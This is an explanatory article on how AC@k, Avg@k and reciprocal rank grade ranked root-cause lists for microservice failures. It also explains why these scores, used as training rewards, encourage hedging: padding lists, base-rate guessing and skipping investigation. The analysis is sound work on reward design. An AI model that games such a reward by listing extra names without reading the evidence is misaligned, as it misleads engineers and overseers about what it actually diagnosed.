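# Scoring ranked root-cause candidate lists and the incentive to hedge

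## Root-cause analysis, candidate lists and how answers are checked

Root-cause analysis (RCA) tries to find the component or fault that started a failure, as opposed to the components that only show its effects. In software operations, programs now do much of this work, and lately these include agents that run on large language models. They usually answer with a candidate list, which ranks the causes they suspect from most to least likely. Researchers grade the list by checking whether the true cause appears at or near the top. They devised these grades to compare methods, but some developers now also train models on them, so it matters which kind of list earns the best grade.

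### A slow order

Much of the research concerns microservice systems. Such a system consists of many small programs, called services, which each run in their own process and call one another over a network. Online Boutique, a demonstration shop from Google, has twelve services. Train Ticket, a booking system that researchers also use, has 64 according to *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 735 recorded failures. Teams can update and scale each service separately, but *A Goal-Driven Survey on Root Cause Analysis* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this design moves complexity out of the code and into the interactions between services, where it is hard to tell a service that has failed from one that merely depends on it.

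*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) gives the example of a customer who places an order and sees the page hang. The request passes through a chain of services, and the fault is in the payment service. Payment responds late, so the service that called it responds late, and so on up to the frontend, which is the only part the customer sees. An engineer who starts at the frontend will see that it is very slow but find no fault there.

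The engineer can use three main kinds of records, together called telemetry, to get from the frontend to payment. Metrics are numbers sampled at regular intervals, such as processor use, memory, latency and error rate. Here, the latency of several services rises at about the same time. Logs are the timestamped lines of text that programs write as they run. A trace records a single request's path between services and when each operation began and ended, so it shows which calls were waiting on others. With a complete trace of the slow order, the engineer could follow the delay to payment in a few steps. But there is a lot of telemetry to read. *ThinkFL* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 18,000 lines from one minute of a system's activity.

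The vocabulary is fairly settled. A failure is a service's inability to do its job, a fault is the underlying cause, and a symptom is an observable sign of the failure. In their survey, Fang and colleagues add the trigger, an event that activates an existing fault. If a service with a memory leak crashes during a burst of traffic, the leak is the root cause, the burst is the trigger and the crash is the symptom. Turning traffic away restores the service temporarily but doesn't fix the leak.

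Symptoms can be misleading because they spread from service to service through calls. In the test incident of *Causely*, a vendor's benchmark study (2026), a defect in the payment code caused every transaction to be rejected but triggered no infrastructure alarms, while errors rose in checkout, accounting and shipping. Such symptoms also mislead automated investigators. In one case that Zhang and colleagues examined, a language-model system stopped after finding an anomaly in the recommendation service, although the cause was three layers deeper, in the product catalogue. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) coded the mistakes in 154 failed investigations by one agent framework. The agent trusted the most conspicuous anomaly, without considering whether it was cause or symptom, in 42% of the failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% of those with Qwen3.5-Plus.

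How often the symptoms point to the wrong service depends heavily on the test set. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 737 cases from older public datasets. Only the faulty service showed pronounced symptoms in 68% of them, and the symptoms were stronger somewhere else in 14%. The crude rule of picking the service with the most alerts did about as well as the best published methods on most of these datasets, and sometimes better. On a new benchmark with longer chains of calls, the same rule ranked the true service first in 28% of cases, compared with 37% for the best published method. Language-model agents have since done better. On 500 cases from that benchmark, Lu and colleagues measured first-guess accuracy between 43% and 90%, depending on the agent and the model behind it.

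### Where the right answer comes from

Calculating any of these percentages requires knowing the true cause. Real failures are difficult to collect as data, so researchers mostly create their own. They run a copy of a system under simulated traffic, record it while it is healthy, break something on purpose and record it again. The fault might be a process that overloads the processor, a rule that drops network packets, or a bug in the source code. This method is called fault injection. The experimenter's settings (what kind of fault, in which component) serve as the ground truth, the recorded true cause of the case, so the origin is known even when the failure spreads.

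Of the 9,152 faults that Fang and colleagues injected for their benchmark, 84.4% had no effect that a user could notice. Some of the artificial load was too light to matter, or so heavy that the operating system killed the process producing it. Other faults were in code that the simulated traffic never reached. The researchers removed these cases and kept 1,430. A dataset without such a filter may contain cases in which the telemetry shows little or no sign of the recorded cause, and a method is unlikely to score on those except by a lucky guess.

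The other problem with injected faults is that the experimenter decides how often each one occurs. In the same benchmark, some fault types have very many possible targets in the code and others only a handful, so the counts are uneven, and the researchers concede that their mix may not match production. A cause's base rate is its frequency in a set of cases, before anyone has looked at the evidence. In an injected dataset, the base rates come largely from the injection plan, but a model can still learn them.

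Graders must also decide how precisely an answer has to name the cause. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a checkout service that runs as several identical copies, called pods, each on a machine called a node. If the pod checkoutservice-0 is overloaded, the whole service and the node may also look slow, but the root cause is the pod. Other graders require the metric that reveals the fault, such as the processor use of one container, or the fault type, such as processor overload or network delay. In the benchmark of Fang and colleagues, the labels form a tree that runs from the service down to, where applicable, a single function. An answer that is correct at one level is also correct at the coarser levels above it, but not necessarily at the finer levels below.

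People need root causes identified at different levels. An on-call engineer may only need to know which service to roll back, while the developer fixing it needs the faulty line. In grading, the level also determines how likely a guess is to be correct. A shop with twelve services has twelve possible answers at the service level, but it may have dozens or more at the metric level.

### Why investigators return lists

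Even when every case has a recorded cause, the evidence is often too thin to support a single answer, which is the main reason for accepting a ranked list. Pham describes blind spots, which are services that produce no traces because they are new, come from a third party, or use a framework that does not support tracing. A fault can also remove its own evidence. A pod that has died stops emitting telemetry, and a method that looks for unusual activity may classify the silent pod as healthy. Several causes then fit the same records, so a careful investigator ends up with a posterior, a probability for each possible cause given the evidence. A ranked list is a rough way to report it.

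Lists are also useful to engineers, who can check a few suspects but not sixty. On the harder benchmark, the crude alert-counting rule ranked the true service first in 28% of cases but among the first five in 80%. For one fault type, in which requests abort midway, the figures were 13% and 93%. An engineer willing to check five services would have found the rule very useful, even though its first guess was usually wrong. It is therefore reasonable for the standard scores (AC@k, Avg@k and reciprocal rank) to give credit when the true cause is near the top but not first.

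But engineers need time to rule out wrong entries, and outages are expensive. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $23,000 a minute for large companies. They object that top-k accuracy doesn't measure the work of going through a ranked list.

The standard check also leaves out the investigator's reasoning, because a program only compares the names on the list with the recorded cause. In results that Lu and colleagues cite from OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark that also records the path along which each fault spread, 76.0% of agents identified a correct service, but only 61.5% followed a verified path to it. *DataTrace* (2026), which deals with defects in data pipelines, addresses lucky guesses by grading the evidence and reasoning behind an answer, then using that grade to train the model.

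### From a grade to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes for mathematics and code problems, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

A common method for language models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and the procedure compares each answer with the rest of its group. In the usual form, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, an answer with reward r gets the advantage

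advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Answers that earn more than the group's average reward have a positive advantage, as *DeepDiver* (2025) also explains, and training makes the model more likely to produce them and less likely to produce those below the average. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the numerator in the formula is zero for each of them, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. When the rewards differ, GRPO reinforces a higher-scoring answer in the same way whether it scored higher because the model read the traces properly or because it listed more names.

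A score that did little harm in comparisons can become a problem when it is used to train a language model. An older RCA algorithm might rank services by a fixed calculation on the graph of their calls, so its ranking for a given incident is the same whichever score a researcher applies afterwards. If the score overrates long lists, it does so about equally for every algorithm that ranks all the services, and the comparison between them is still useful. The comparison is not perfect, because people also tune algorithms by hand to do well on benchmarks, but that is slow and leaves most of the method unchanged. Training a language model, however, can change the length, order and contents of its list in whatever way raises the score. Researchers have already trained a model on a score of this kind, as Zhang and colleagues used reciprocal rank directly as the reward in one of their experiments.

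When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This general pattern is called Goodhart's law. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it using two quantities, the true objective that developers care about and a proxy reward that they can compute. Optimizing the proxy can cause problems wherever the two rank answers differently. Early in training, a higher proxy reward tends to go with better answers, but under strong optimization it may no longer do so. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which continued training against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as measured by a better one.

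That evidence applies only partly to RCA. Those experiments used a learned model of human preference, which can misjudge an answer. An RCA score is a formula applied to a known cause, so it won't count a wrong name as correct as long as the label is right. Its weakness is that the formula leaves out relevant information, such as the number of wrong names listed with the right one.

### Twelve services, one cause

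An invented case, small enough to work through by hand, makes the choice concrete. A system has twelve services and exactly one of them is at fault. After reading all the telemetry there is, the investigator holds this posterior:

| Service | Probability of being the cause |
|---|---|
| A | 0.45 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.12 |
| D | 0.08 |
| E | 0.05 |
| the other seven together | 0.10 |

Service A is clearly the most likely cause, but the cause is more likely than not to be something else. The investigator could submit A alone, A and B, the first five candidates, or all twelve. The posterior gives a sensible order for the list but doesn't determine its length. For an engineer, the length would depend on how long each check takes and how serious it would be to miss the cause, while for a model in training it depends on the reward.

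Hedging means choosing an answer to earn credit whichever of several possible causes is the true one. One form is shotgun listing, in which the investigator submits many candidates regardless of the evidence. Another is base-rate guessing, in which the investigator names the usual causes without using the evidence from the case. If payment faults make up a third of a dataset, a base-rate guesser ranks payment first every time, even when the logs clearly point to a shipping fault.

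Both of these differ from honest uncertainty. An investigator that reports the table above, including the probabilities, names a dozen possible causes without hedging, because it states how strongly it believes in each. A good posterior also starts from base rates, but base-rate guessing never updates them on the evidence.

An honest investigator, a shotgun lister and a base-rate guesser might all submit A, B, C, D, E in that order, and a grader who saw only the names would have to give them the same mark. Their answers differ once the evidence changes. Suppose a new log line makes it nearly certain that the fault is in D. The honest investigator moves D to the top and drops most of the others, or keeps them with tiny probabilities. The shotgun lister still submits a long list, perhaps with D now first, and the base-rate guesser still puts the usual name first.

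## How AC@k, Avg@k and reciprocal rank are computed

The grader in the twelve-service example has only an ordered list of names and the recorded cause. AC@k, Avg@k and reciprocal rank each turn these into a number between 0 and 1. All three depend on the position of the true cause, but they differ in how much credit they give each position.

### AC@k

AC@k measures how many of the true causes appear in the first k entries of the list. In RCAEval, Pham and colleagues define it as

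AC@k = (1 / |A|) × Σ over a ∈ A of { Σ over i < k of [Rᵃ(i) ∈ Vᵃ] } / min(k, |Vᵃ|)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | the set of failure cases in the test |
| \|A\| | the number of cases |
| a | one of those cases |
| Rᵃ(i) | the entry at position i of the list submitted for case a |
| Vᵃ | the set of true causes of case a |
| [Rᵃ(i) ∈ Vᵃ] | 1 if that entry is a true cause, 0 if it is not |
| min(k, \|Vᵃ\|) | the smaller of k and the number of true causes |

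For each case, the grader counts the true causes among the first k entries and divides by the smaller of k and the total number of true causes. It then averages the results over all cases.

The condition i < k covers the first k entries only if positions start at 0. If they start at 1, the formula as printed covers one entry too few, and AC@1 is zero for every method.

Most test cases have a single true cause, because the experimenters broke one thing. The denominator is then 1 for every k, and the case scores 1 if the cause is in the first k entries and 0 otherwise. If payment is the cause and the investigator lists it third, AC@1 and AC@2 are 0, and AC@k is 1 for every k of 3 or more. Averaged over many cases, AC@3 is the share of cases with the true cause in the top three.

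Papers use different names for AC@k. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026), an audit of three RCA benchmarks, uses Acc@1 for the share of cases with the true cause in first place. *Adaptive Root Cause Localization for Microservice Systems with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses Recall@k for the share with the true cause in the first k. Both are the same as AC@k when each case has one cause, with k = 1 for Acc@1.

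The same method can look weak or strong depending on k. On one of the six datasets that Zhang, Jia and colleagues used, an older method called MicroRank put the true cause first in 0.9% of cases, in the top five in 60.5% and in the top ten in 76.2%.

### Avg@k and reciprocal rank

Avg@k combines several of these scores, so that a cause in first place earns more than one in fifth. It is the mean of AC@1, AC@2 and so on up to AC@k:

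Avg@k = (1 / k) × (AC@1 + AC@2 + … + AC@k)

For a case with one true cause at rank r, this reduces to something simpler (here ranks count from 1, in the ordinary way). AC@j is 0 for every j below r and 1 from j = r onwards. If r is no greater than k, there are k − r + 1 ones among the k values, so

Avg@k = (k − r + 1) / k

Avg@k is 0 if the cause is below rank k or missing from the list. For k = 5, the score drops by 0.2 with each place the cause moves down, until it reaches 0.

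Reciprocal rank is 1/r, and its average over cases is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Zhang, Jia and colleagues treat a cause outside the first ten entries as having an infinite rank, which makes its reciprocal rank zero. Without such a cutoff, a method that ranks all 64 services of Train Ticket scores at least 1/64, about 0.016, on every case.

| Rank of the true cause | Avg@5 | Reciprocal rank |
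|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.17 |

Avg@5 and reciprocal rank are equal when the true cause is ranked first or fifth, but differ in between. Avg@5 rises by 0.2 for each place the true cause moves up within the top five. Reciprocal rank rises by 0.5 when the true cause moves from second to first, but by only 0.05 when it moves from fifth to fourth, so it mostly rewards ranking the true cause first.

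Avg@5 and MRR can rank two methods differently. Suppose one method always puts the true cause second. Its Avg@5 is 0.8 and its MRR is 0.5. Another puts the cause first in 60% of cases and leaves it out of the list in the rest, so it scores 0.6 on both. The first method is better by Avg@5, and the second is better by MRR. An on-call engineer might reasonably prefer either, depending on how harmful it is to check one wrong service first.

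Published results show similar reversals between AC@1 and Avg@5, so reporting only one of them can be misleading. When Pham and colleagues tested several methods on faults in Train Ticket, a version of RCD that reads logs and traces as well as metrics had an average AC@1 of 0.10, compared with 0.32 for the metrics version of another method, CIRCA. But RCD ranked the cause in the top three more often (0.64 against 0.47) and had a higher Avg@5 (0.54 against 0.46).

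### Cases with two causes

Now suppose that payment and shipping both failed independently, and that the investigator lists payment first and shipping fourth. AC@1 is 1/1, because the top position has room for only one cause and payment fills it. AC@2 and AC@3 are both 1/2, because there is room for both causes but only payment appears. AC@4 and AC@5 are both 2/2, because shipping is now included. Avg@5 is the mean of the five scores, (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8.

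AC@k can fall as k increases if there is more than one true cause. The denominator grows with k until it reaches the number of true causes, so a wrong entry before then can lower the score by increasing only the denominator. After that, the denominator is fixed and AC@k can only rise or stay level. With a single cause, the denominator is always 1, so AC@k never falls.

Other common measures give different numbers for the same list. OpenCSR, a question-answering project whose questions have several correct answers, distinguishes Hit@K from recall. Hit@K measures whether at least one correct answer is in the top K, while recall is the share of all correct answers found there. Precision is the share of the top K entries that are correct.

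| k | AC@k | At least one cause found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

In every row, AC@k equals the larger of precision and recall, because the formula divides the number of causes found by the smaller of k and the total number of causes, |V|. It equals precision when k is smaller than |V| and recall when k is larger.

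Pham and colleagues describe AC@k as the probability that the top k results include the true root causes. That is a fair description for single-cause cases if "probability" means frequency over the test set. It does not fit the example above, where the first two entries include exactly one of the two causes and AC@2 is 0.5. That value is the share of causes found, not the probability that the entries include them.

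The loose wording does little harm in RCAEval, because each case comes from a fault injected into one service. It would matter on a benchmark with simultaneous faults. Some OpenRCA queries, for example, state several failures, although OpenRCA's official score is instead the fraction of required answer items (component, reason and time) that match the ground truth.

Reciprocal rank is cruder when there are several causes, because it uses only the position of the highest-ranked correct answer (machinelearning.wtf, glossary entry *Mean Reciprocal Rank (MRR)*). The list with payment first and shipping fourth gets 1, and so would a list with payment alone. A grader who cares about the second cause can't use reciprocal rank in this form.

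### When a name appears twice

As written, the AC@k formula checks each position separately and adds up the results, so it counts the true cause twice if it appears twice in the first k entries. If payment is the only true cause and a list names it five times, the list gets AC@1 = 1, AC@2 = 2, and so on up to AC@5 = 5, with an Avg@5 of 3. But Pham and colleagues state that AC@k ranges from 0 to 1, so they must have assumed lists without duplicates.

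When a case has two causes, counting a repeated candidate twice is harder to notice because it can inflate the score without making it impossible. If payment and shipping are both at fault and the list begins with payment twice, AC@2 is 2/2, a perfect score, even though the investigator never mentioned shipping.

Repeated names can arise without any attempt to cheat. Many RCA methods rank metrics, which the grader then has to convert into services. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) takes the service associated with the identified metric. The software makes this easy because each data column is named after its service and metric, such as cart_cpu. A service whose processor use and latency both look abnormal will appear twice in the converted list.

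The sample output on the software's PyPI page, *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, contains such a repeat. Its top five metrics belong to the email, recommendation, cart, checkout and cart services, in that order. If the cart service were the true cause, its rank would be 3 and Avg@5 should be 0.6. The literal formula counts the cart service twice, so AC@1 to AC@5 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and Avg@5 is 0.8.

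A grader can handle repeated causes in two sensible ways, which can give different scores. It can leave the list alone and count each cause only once, or it can delete repeats and move the later entries up. Suppose a list converts to A, A, A, B, and B is the true cause. If the grader leaves the repeats in place, B is at rank 4, so Avg@5 is 0.4 and the reciprocal rank is 0.25. If the grader deletes them, B moves up to rank 2 and the scores double to 0.8 and 0.5. Deleting repeats seems better for a list of services, since an engineer would not check service A three times before going on to B.

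Published scores suggest that RCAEval's code applies some repair. On memory faults in Online Boutique, PyPI lists an Avg@5 of exactly 1.0 for BARO, a method that compares each metric before and after the failure. A memory leak often disturbs several metrics of the same service. Under literal counting, each repeat of the true service in the top five would add to the total, so the average would probably exceed 1. But the score is consistent with either repair. The program Hu and colleagues wrote to run metric-ranking methods on OpenRCA explicitly returns only distinct components when a query covers several failures.

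The simplest protection, especially when the score is a training reward, is to convert every entry to the required level and delete repeats before calculating the score.

### The effect of the metrics on a service's rank

Because metrics are converted to services, a service's position also depends on which metrics the experimenters recorded. Hu and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they ran BARO on two releases of RCAEval's data from Online Boutique. BARO ranked the true service first in 73.6% of cases in the first release and 14.4% in the second.

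The second release, unlike the first, includes disk activity. BARO ranked the disk activity of the application's database first in 77 of the 90 cases, whatever fault the experimenters had injected. The faulty service usually came just behind it and was among the first three in 87.8% of the cases. BARO looks nearly useless under AC@1 but strong under AC@3, mostly because this one misleading measurement tops the list.

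Scores also depend on the input file. The first release has two metric tables for each Train Ticket case, a raw one with more than a thousand columns and a reduced one with about two hundred. With the same formula and cases, BARO's Avg@5 was 0.779 on the reduced table and 0.261 on the raw one.

Graders can also convert an answer from one level to another. Zhang, Jia and colleagues gave older methods credit for the correct service if they named the correct pod, because many of those methods could not name anything coarser than a pod. This is generous to the older methods but probably fair.

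### Short lists and failed outputs

An investigator may submit fewer than k entries. The natural reading of the formula is that an empty position contains no true cause, so it adds nothing to the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. A list with only the correct answer therefore has an Avg@5 of 1, the same as a five-entry list with the correct answer at the top. If the single entry is wrong, the score is 0, and filling the other four positions might have raised it.

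Comparisons between methods can be uneven when one gives fewer candidates than another. RCLAgent, the language-model system that Zhang, Jia and colleagues built, names one cause after examining a single request. On the dataset where MicroRank's first candidate was so often wrong, RCLAgent's single answer was right 78.6% of the time, slightly more often than MicroRank's list of ten included the right cause (76.2%).

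The program may crash, return an empty list or name something that isn't a component of the system. The formula divides by |A|, the number of all cases, so these failures should count as zero, but some evaluations leave them out of the average.

Hu and colleagues found an example in the published RCAEval results. Pham and colleagues report an AC@1 of 0.66 for TraceRCA, a trace-based method, on the 90 Train Ticket cases of the second release. When Hu and colleagues ran TraceRCA, it crashed on 17 of those cases, and they could reproduce the published values only by excluding them. Over all 90 cases, AC@1 was 0.533. The two scores correspond to 48 correct answers out of 73 completed cases and 48 out of 90.

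CIRCA leads TraceRCA by 0.011 on this data when failures are counted as zero, but trails it by 0.113 when they are left out. This was the only one of 71 comparisons between published methods on the second release that reversed, and none did in the rest of the audit. How failures are treated can badly distort an individual score but still have little effect on the order of the methods.

How the grader treats crashed cases would matter more in training. An investigator that is right in 90% of 60 easy cases and 30% of 30 hard ones gets 63 of 90 right, or 0.70. If it crashes on every hard case, its score rises to 0.90 when the grader drops those cases and falls to 0.60 when the grader counts them as zero. Only counting them as zero gives a model a reason to attempt the hard cases.

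Other failures are hard to detect because the program still produces a complete ranking. CausalRCA depended on a function that a newer version of a software library had removed. The program caught the error and returned the input file's columns in their original order as its ranking. This happened in all 30 test runs with the newer version and in none with an older version.

CIRCA had a similar problem. A repeated column header in 50 of the 125 Online Boutique tables made it return the column order as its ranking on 49 of them. Its AC@1 on those 50 tables was 0.22, all or nearly all of it due to luck, and rose to 0.82 after Hu and colleagues removed the extra column. RCAEval's developers have since fixed both problems. Counting missing answers would not have revealed either failure, but a grader can detect this kind by checking whether the ranking matches the order of the input columns.

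### Where the scores came from, and why k is small

These scores closely resemble measures from information retrieval, the study of search engines. A search engine returns a ranked list of documents, and people separately judge which ones are relevant. Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result.

A software failure usually has one recorded cause, whereas a search may have hundreds of relevant documents. With one cause, precision at 5 cannot exceed 0.2, even for a perfect ranking. AC@k differs from precision at k mainly in dividing by min(k, |V|) instead of k, which lets a perfect ranking score 1.

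RCA researchers have adopted AC@k and Avg@k from earlier papers. *CausalRCA* (Xin, Chen and Zhao, 2023) cites two 2020 papers for these metrics, one of which introduced MicroCause. Pham, Ha and Zhang also cite the MicroCause paper, along with those on Microscope, CIRCA, RCD and CausalRCA. They give the formula that later appeared in RCAEval, with the same condition i < k and the same description of AC@k as a probability.

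The cutoff k is a guess about how many candidates an engineer will inspect before giving up on the list. Xin and colleagues use AC@1 as the strictest test, AC@3 as a looser test of whether a method still helps operators narrow down the candidates quickly, and Avg@5 as a summary of overall performance.

The difficulty of scoring well at a fixed k depends on the number of candidates. Five entries cover almost half of the services in Online Boutique but less than a tenth of those in Train Ticket, so a high AC@5 is much easier to reach in Online Boutique. When the candidates are individual metrics, even a good method may score close to zero. When Xin and colleagues searched all the metrics of a small web shop at once, the true metric ranked about 13th on average. They reported the rank itself for that experiment because AC@1 and AC@3 would have shown very little.

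## Why these scores reward listing more causes

The cutoff k may be only a guess at how many candidates an engineer will check, but once the score becomes a reward, k also determines which list is worth submitting. To find that list in the twelve-service example, suppose the investigator has read the evidence, holds the posterior given earlier (A 0.45, B 0.20, C 0.12, D 0.08, E 0.05, and the remaining 0.10 split evenly among the other seven services), and aims for the highest expected score. The results on the best list and on the value of investigating are derived from the formulas, not from experiments, so a trained model may not behave this way.

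### The best list under each score

Assume that exactly one service is at fault and that the list has no repeats, so a case scores 1 under AC@k if the cause is in the first k entries and 0 otherwise. Let q₁ be the probability that the first entry is the cause, q₂ the probability that the second is, and so on. Then

expected AC@k = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k

Each named service adds its probability of being the cause to this sum, while an empty slot adds nothing. Filling a free slot therefore never lowers the expected score, and it raises the score if the added service has any chance of being the cause. The best list consists of the k most probable services, in any order. *Analysis and Optimization of Loss Functions for Multiclass, Top-k, and Multilabel Classification* (2016) proves the same result for classifiers that may make k guesses, where the lowest achievable error is one minus the sum of the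 k largest probabilities.

Avg@k and reciprocal rank multiply each probability by a weight that falls with position:

expected Avg@5 = q₁ + 0.8q₂ + 0.6q₃ + 0.4q₄ + 0.2q₅

expected reciprocal rank = q₁ + q₂/2 + q₃/3 + q₄/4 + …

Order now matters, because swapping a less probable service with a more probable one below it raises the expected score by the difference in their probabilities times the difference in their weights. The best order is therefore from most to least probable. But all five weights in Avg@5 are positive, so it is still best to submit at least five names. The weights in reciprocal rank never reach zero, so without a cutoff it is best to list all twelve services.

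| List submitted | AC@1 | AC@5 | Avg@5 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A, B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.724 | 0.62 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.27 |
| all twelve, most probable first | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.724 | 0.632 |

Naming only A earns 0.45 on every measure. Adding the next four suspects doubles AC@5 but raises Avg@5 and reciprocal rank by less, because those two measures give less credit to names lower in the list. Service E, for example, adds 0.05 to AC@5 but only 0.01 to each of the other two. The extra names don't change AC@1.

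A grader could also give full credit for the true cause anywhere on a list of any length. The expected score would then be the total probability of all the services listed, so an investigator could score 1 by listing all twelve without reading any telemetry. AC@k has the same flaw when k is at least the number of services. Giving less credit at lower ranks reduces the reward for listing every service. All twelve services in random order earn an expected reciprocal rank of 0.26, well below the 0.45 for naming A alone.

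When a case has several true causes, adding another distinct name still can't lower AC@k, because the denominator depends on the case, not the list. The best order can change, though. The probability ranking principle, a result from search-engine research, ranks documents in descending order of their probability of being relevant. *Introductory review to quantum information retrieval* (2020) gives its two assumptions: users read the results in order, and the usefulness of one result doesn't depend on the others. *Dynamic Information Retrieval* (2016) has an example in which a more varied ranking does better because the results are not independent.

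The same can happen in RCA. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that A and B failed together and a 0.4 probability that C failed alone. The order A, B, C has an expected reciprocal rank of 0.73. The order A, C, B has 0.80, even though B is more likely than C to have failed, because C covers the case where neither A nor B failed.

The advantage of a longer list doesn't depend on the posterior. If a list has a free slot in the first k positions, adding a new name at the end either leaves the score unchanged or raises it, whatever the true cause is. In GRPO, the answers in a group all concern the same case, so the extended list never earns less than the original and sometimes earns more. A model could therefore learn to lengthen its lists without estimating its own uncertainty.

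GRPO can also magnify small rewards for extra names, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight answers list A to D, the eighth adds E, and E is the cause. The extra name earns 1 under AC@5 and only 0.2 under Avg@5, but the eighth answer's advantage is about 2.6 either way, because the division cancels the difference in scale. Avg@5's small weight on fifth place matters more when the answers also disagree about the top entries.

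### What further investigation is worth

Suppose one more search through the logs would identify the cause with certainty. Expected AC@1 would rise from 0.45 to 1, a gain of 0.55, while expected AC@5 would rise from 0.90 to 1, a gain of 0.10. If the developers subtract a penalty from the score for tool calls or computing time, and the penalty for this search is 0.2, the search is worth doing under AC@1, but an investigator scored on AC@5 does better to skip it and submit five names.

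| Score | Best expected score before the search | Gain from settling the cause | Gain minus a cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC@1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| AC@2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| AC@3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | +0.03 |
| AC@4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| AC@5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Avg@5 | 0.724 | 0.276 | +0.076 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.632 | 0.368 | +0.168 |

Under AC@k, knowing the cause for certain raises the expected score by the probability that the cause is outside the top k. This gain falls as k rises and is zero once k reaches the number of services.

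Most investigative steps reveal less than this. For example, a check might show only whether B is at fault. Under AC@1, this check raises the expected score by 0.20, because B is at fault in one case out of five and the investigator then names B instead of A. Under AC@5, the gain is only 0.014. Confirming B adds nothing, since B was already on the list, but clearing B frees a slot for one of the seven unlikely services. Under Avg@5, the gain is 0.093, mostly because the true cause moves up the list.

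A large k can weaken training even when searching carries no penalty. Suppose the model finds the cause by searching in some answers of a GRPO group, and in the rest it just submits the five best guesses, with A first. Under AC@5, the rewards differ only if the cause is outside those five, which happens in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, every answer scores 1 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under AC@1, the rewards differ in 55% of cases.

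The size of this effect depends on how much of the probability the top k candidates cover. If an investigator had no idea which of 64 services was at fault, five guesses would cover only 8% of the probability, so identifying the cause would add 0.92 even to AC@5. On the harder benchmark of Fang and colleagues, the alert-counting rule ranks the true cause first in 28% of cases and in the top five in 80%. A model that copied this rule could gain up to 0.72 under AC@1 by diagnosing better, but only 0.20 under AC@5.

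### The argument for lists

A ranked list can still be a good answer. The case for lists is that the evidence often leaves several causes open, a person will check the suggestions, and that person learns more from a few ranked names than from one. In the twelve-service example, an investigator that names only A is wrong 55% of the time, and the engineer then has no other suggestion to check.

Even an unlikely entry can be useful to someone who reads in order and stops at the cause. Service E has a probability of only 0.05, but once the engineer has ruled out A, B, C and D, that rises to 0.05/0.15, or one in three, so E is well worth checking. In the other 85% of cases, the engineer finds the cause earlier and never checks E. The engineer makes 2.28 checks on average before finding the cause or reaching the end of the list if the five suspects are in descending order of probability, and 4.12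 if the order is reversed, though AC@5 is the same for both.

An experiment in debugging, where tools rank suspicious lines of code, supports the use of lists. In *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues gave 36 professional developers real bugs from four Java projects. One group had a list with the faulty line in the top five, another had a list with it in places six to ten, and the rest had no list.

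| Help given | Average time to fix a bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty line in the top five | 11 minutes | 98% |
| Faulty line in places six to ten | 16 minutes | 94% |
| No list | 26 minutes | 77% |

The other entries were random lines that the program had executed, so even a list that was mostly padding saved a lot of time. The developers' reading habits also give some support to k = 5. Three quarters of those with a list went through the first five entries in order, but only a third read the sixth next.

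However, every list in this experiment included the true fault, so the experiment doesn't measure how much time a list without it would waste. An investigator that submits A to E in the twelve-service example leaves out the cause 10% of the time. Xia and colleagues observed that developers who couldn't find the fault among the suggestions stopped trusting the tool and went back to ordinary debugging.

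An older study, Parnin and Orso's *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, was less favourable. Graduate students looked for one bug in a Tetris game and another in a program that reads XML files. They often jumped around the list, and several gave up on the tool in the XML task after too many false leads. Moving the faulty line from place 7 to 35 in one task, and from 83 to 16 in the other, had no significant effect on how long the students took. That comparison had only ten participants, and Xia and colleagues object that readers probably distrust a list whether the fault is at place 83 or 16.

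In the same study, ten students clicked on the faulty line at some point, but only one of them stopped using the tool there. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. This result is more of a problem for the argument, because the figure of 2.28 checks depends on readers recognising the cause when they reach it, and these students mostly didn't. Neither study involved operators dealing with an outage, and checking a service may be easier or harder than checking a line of code.

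### When a program makes the repair

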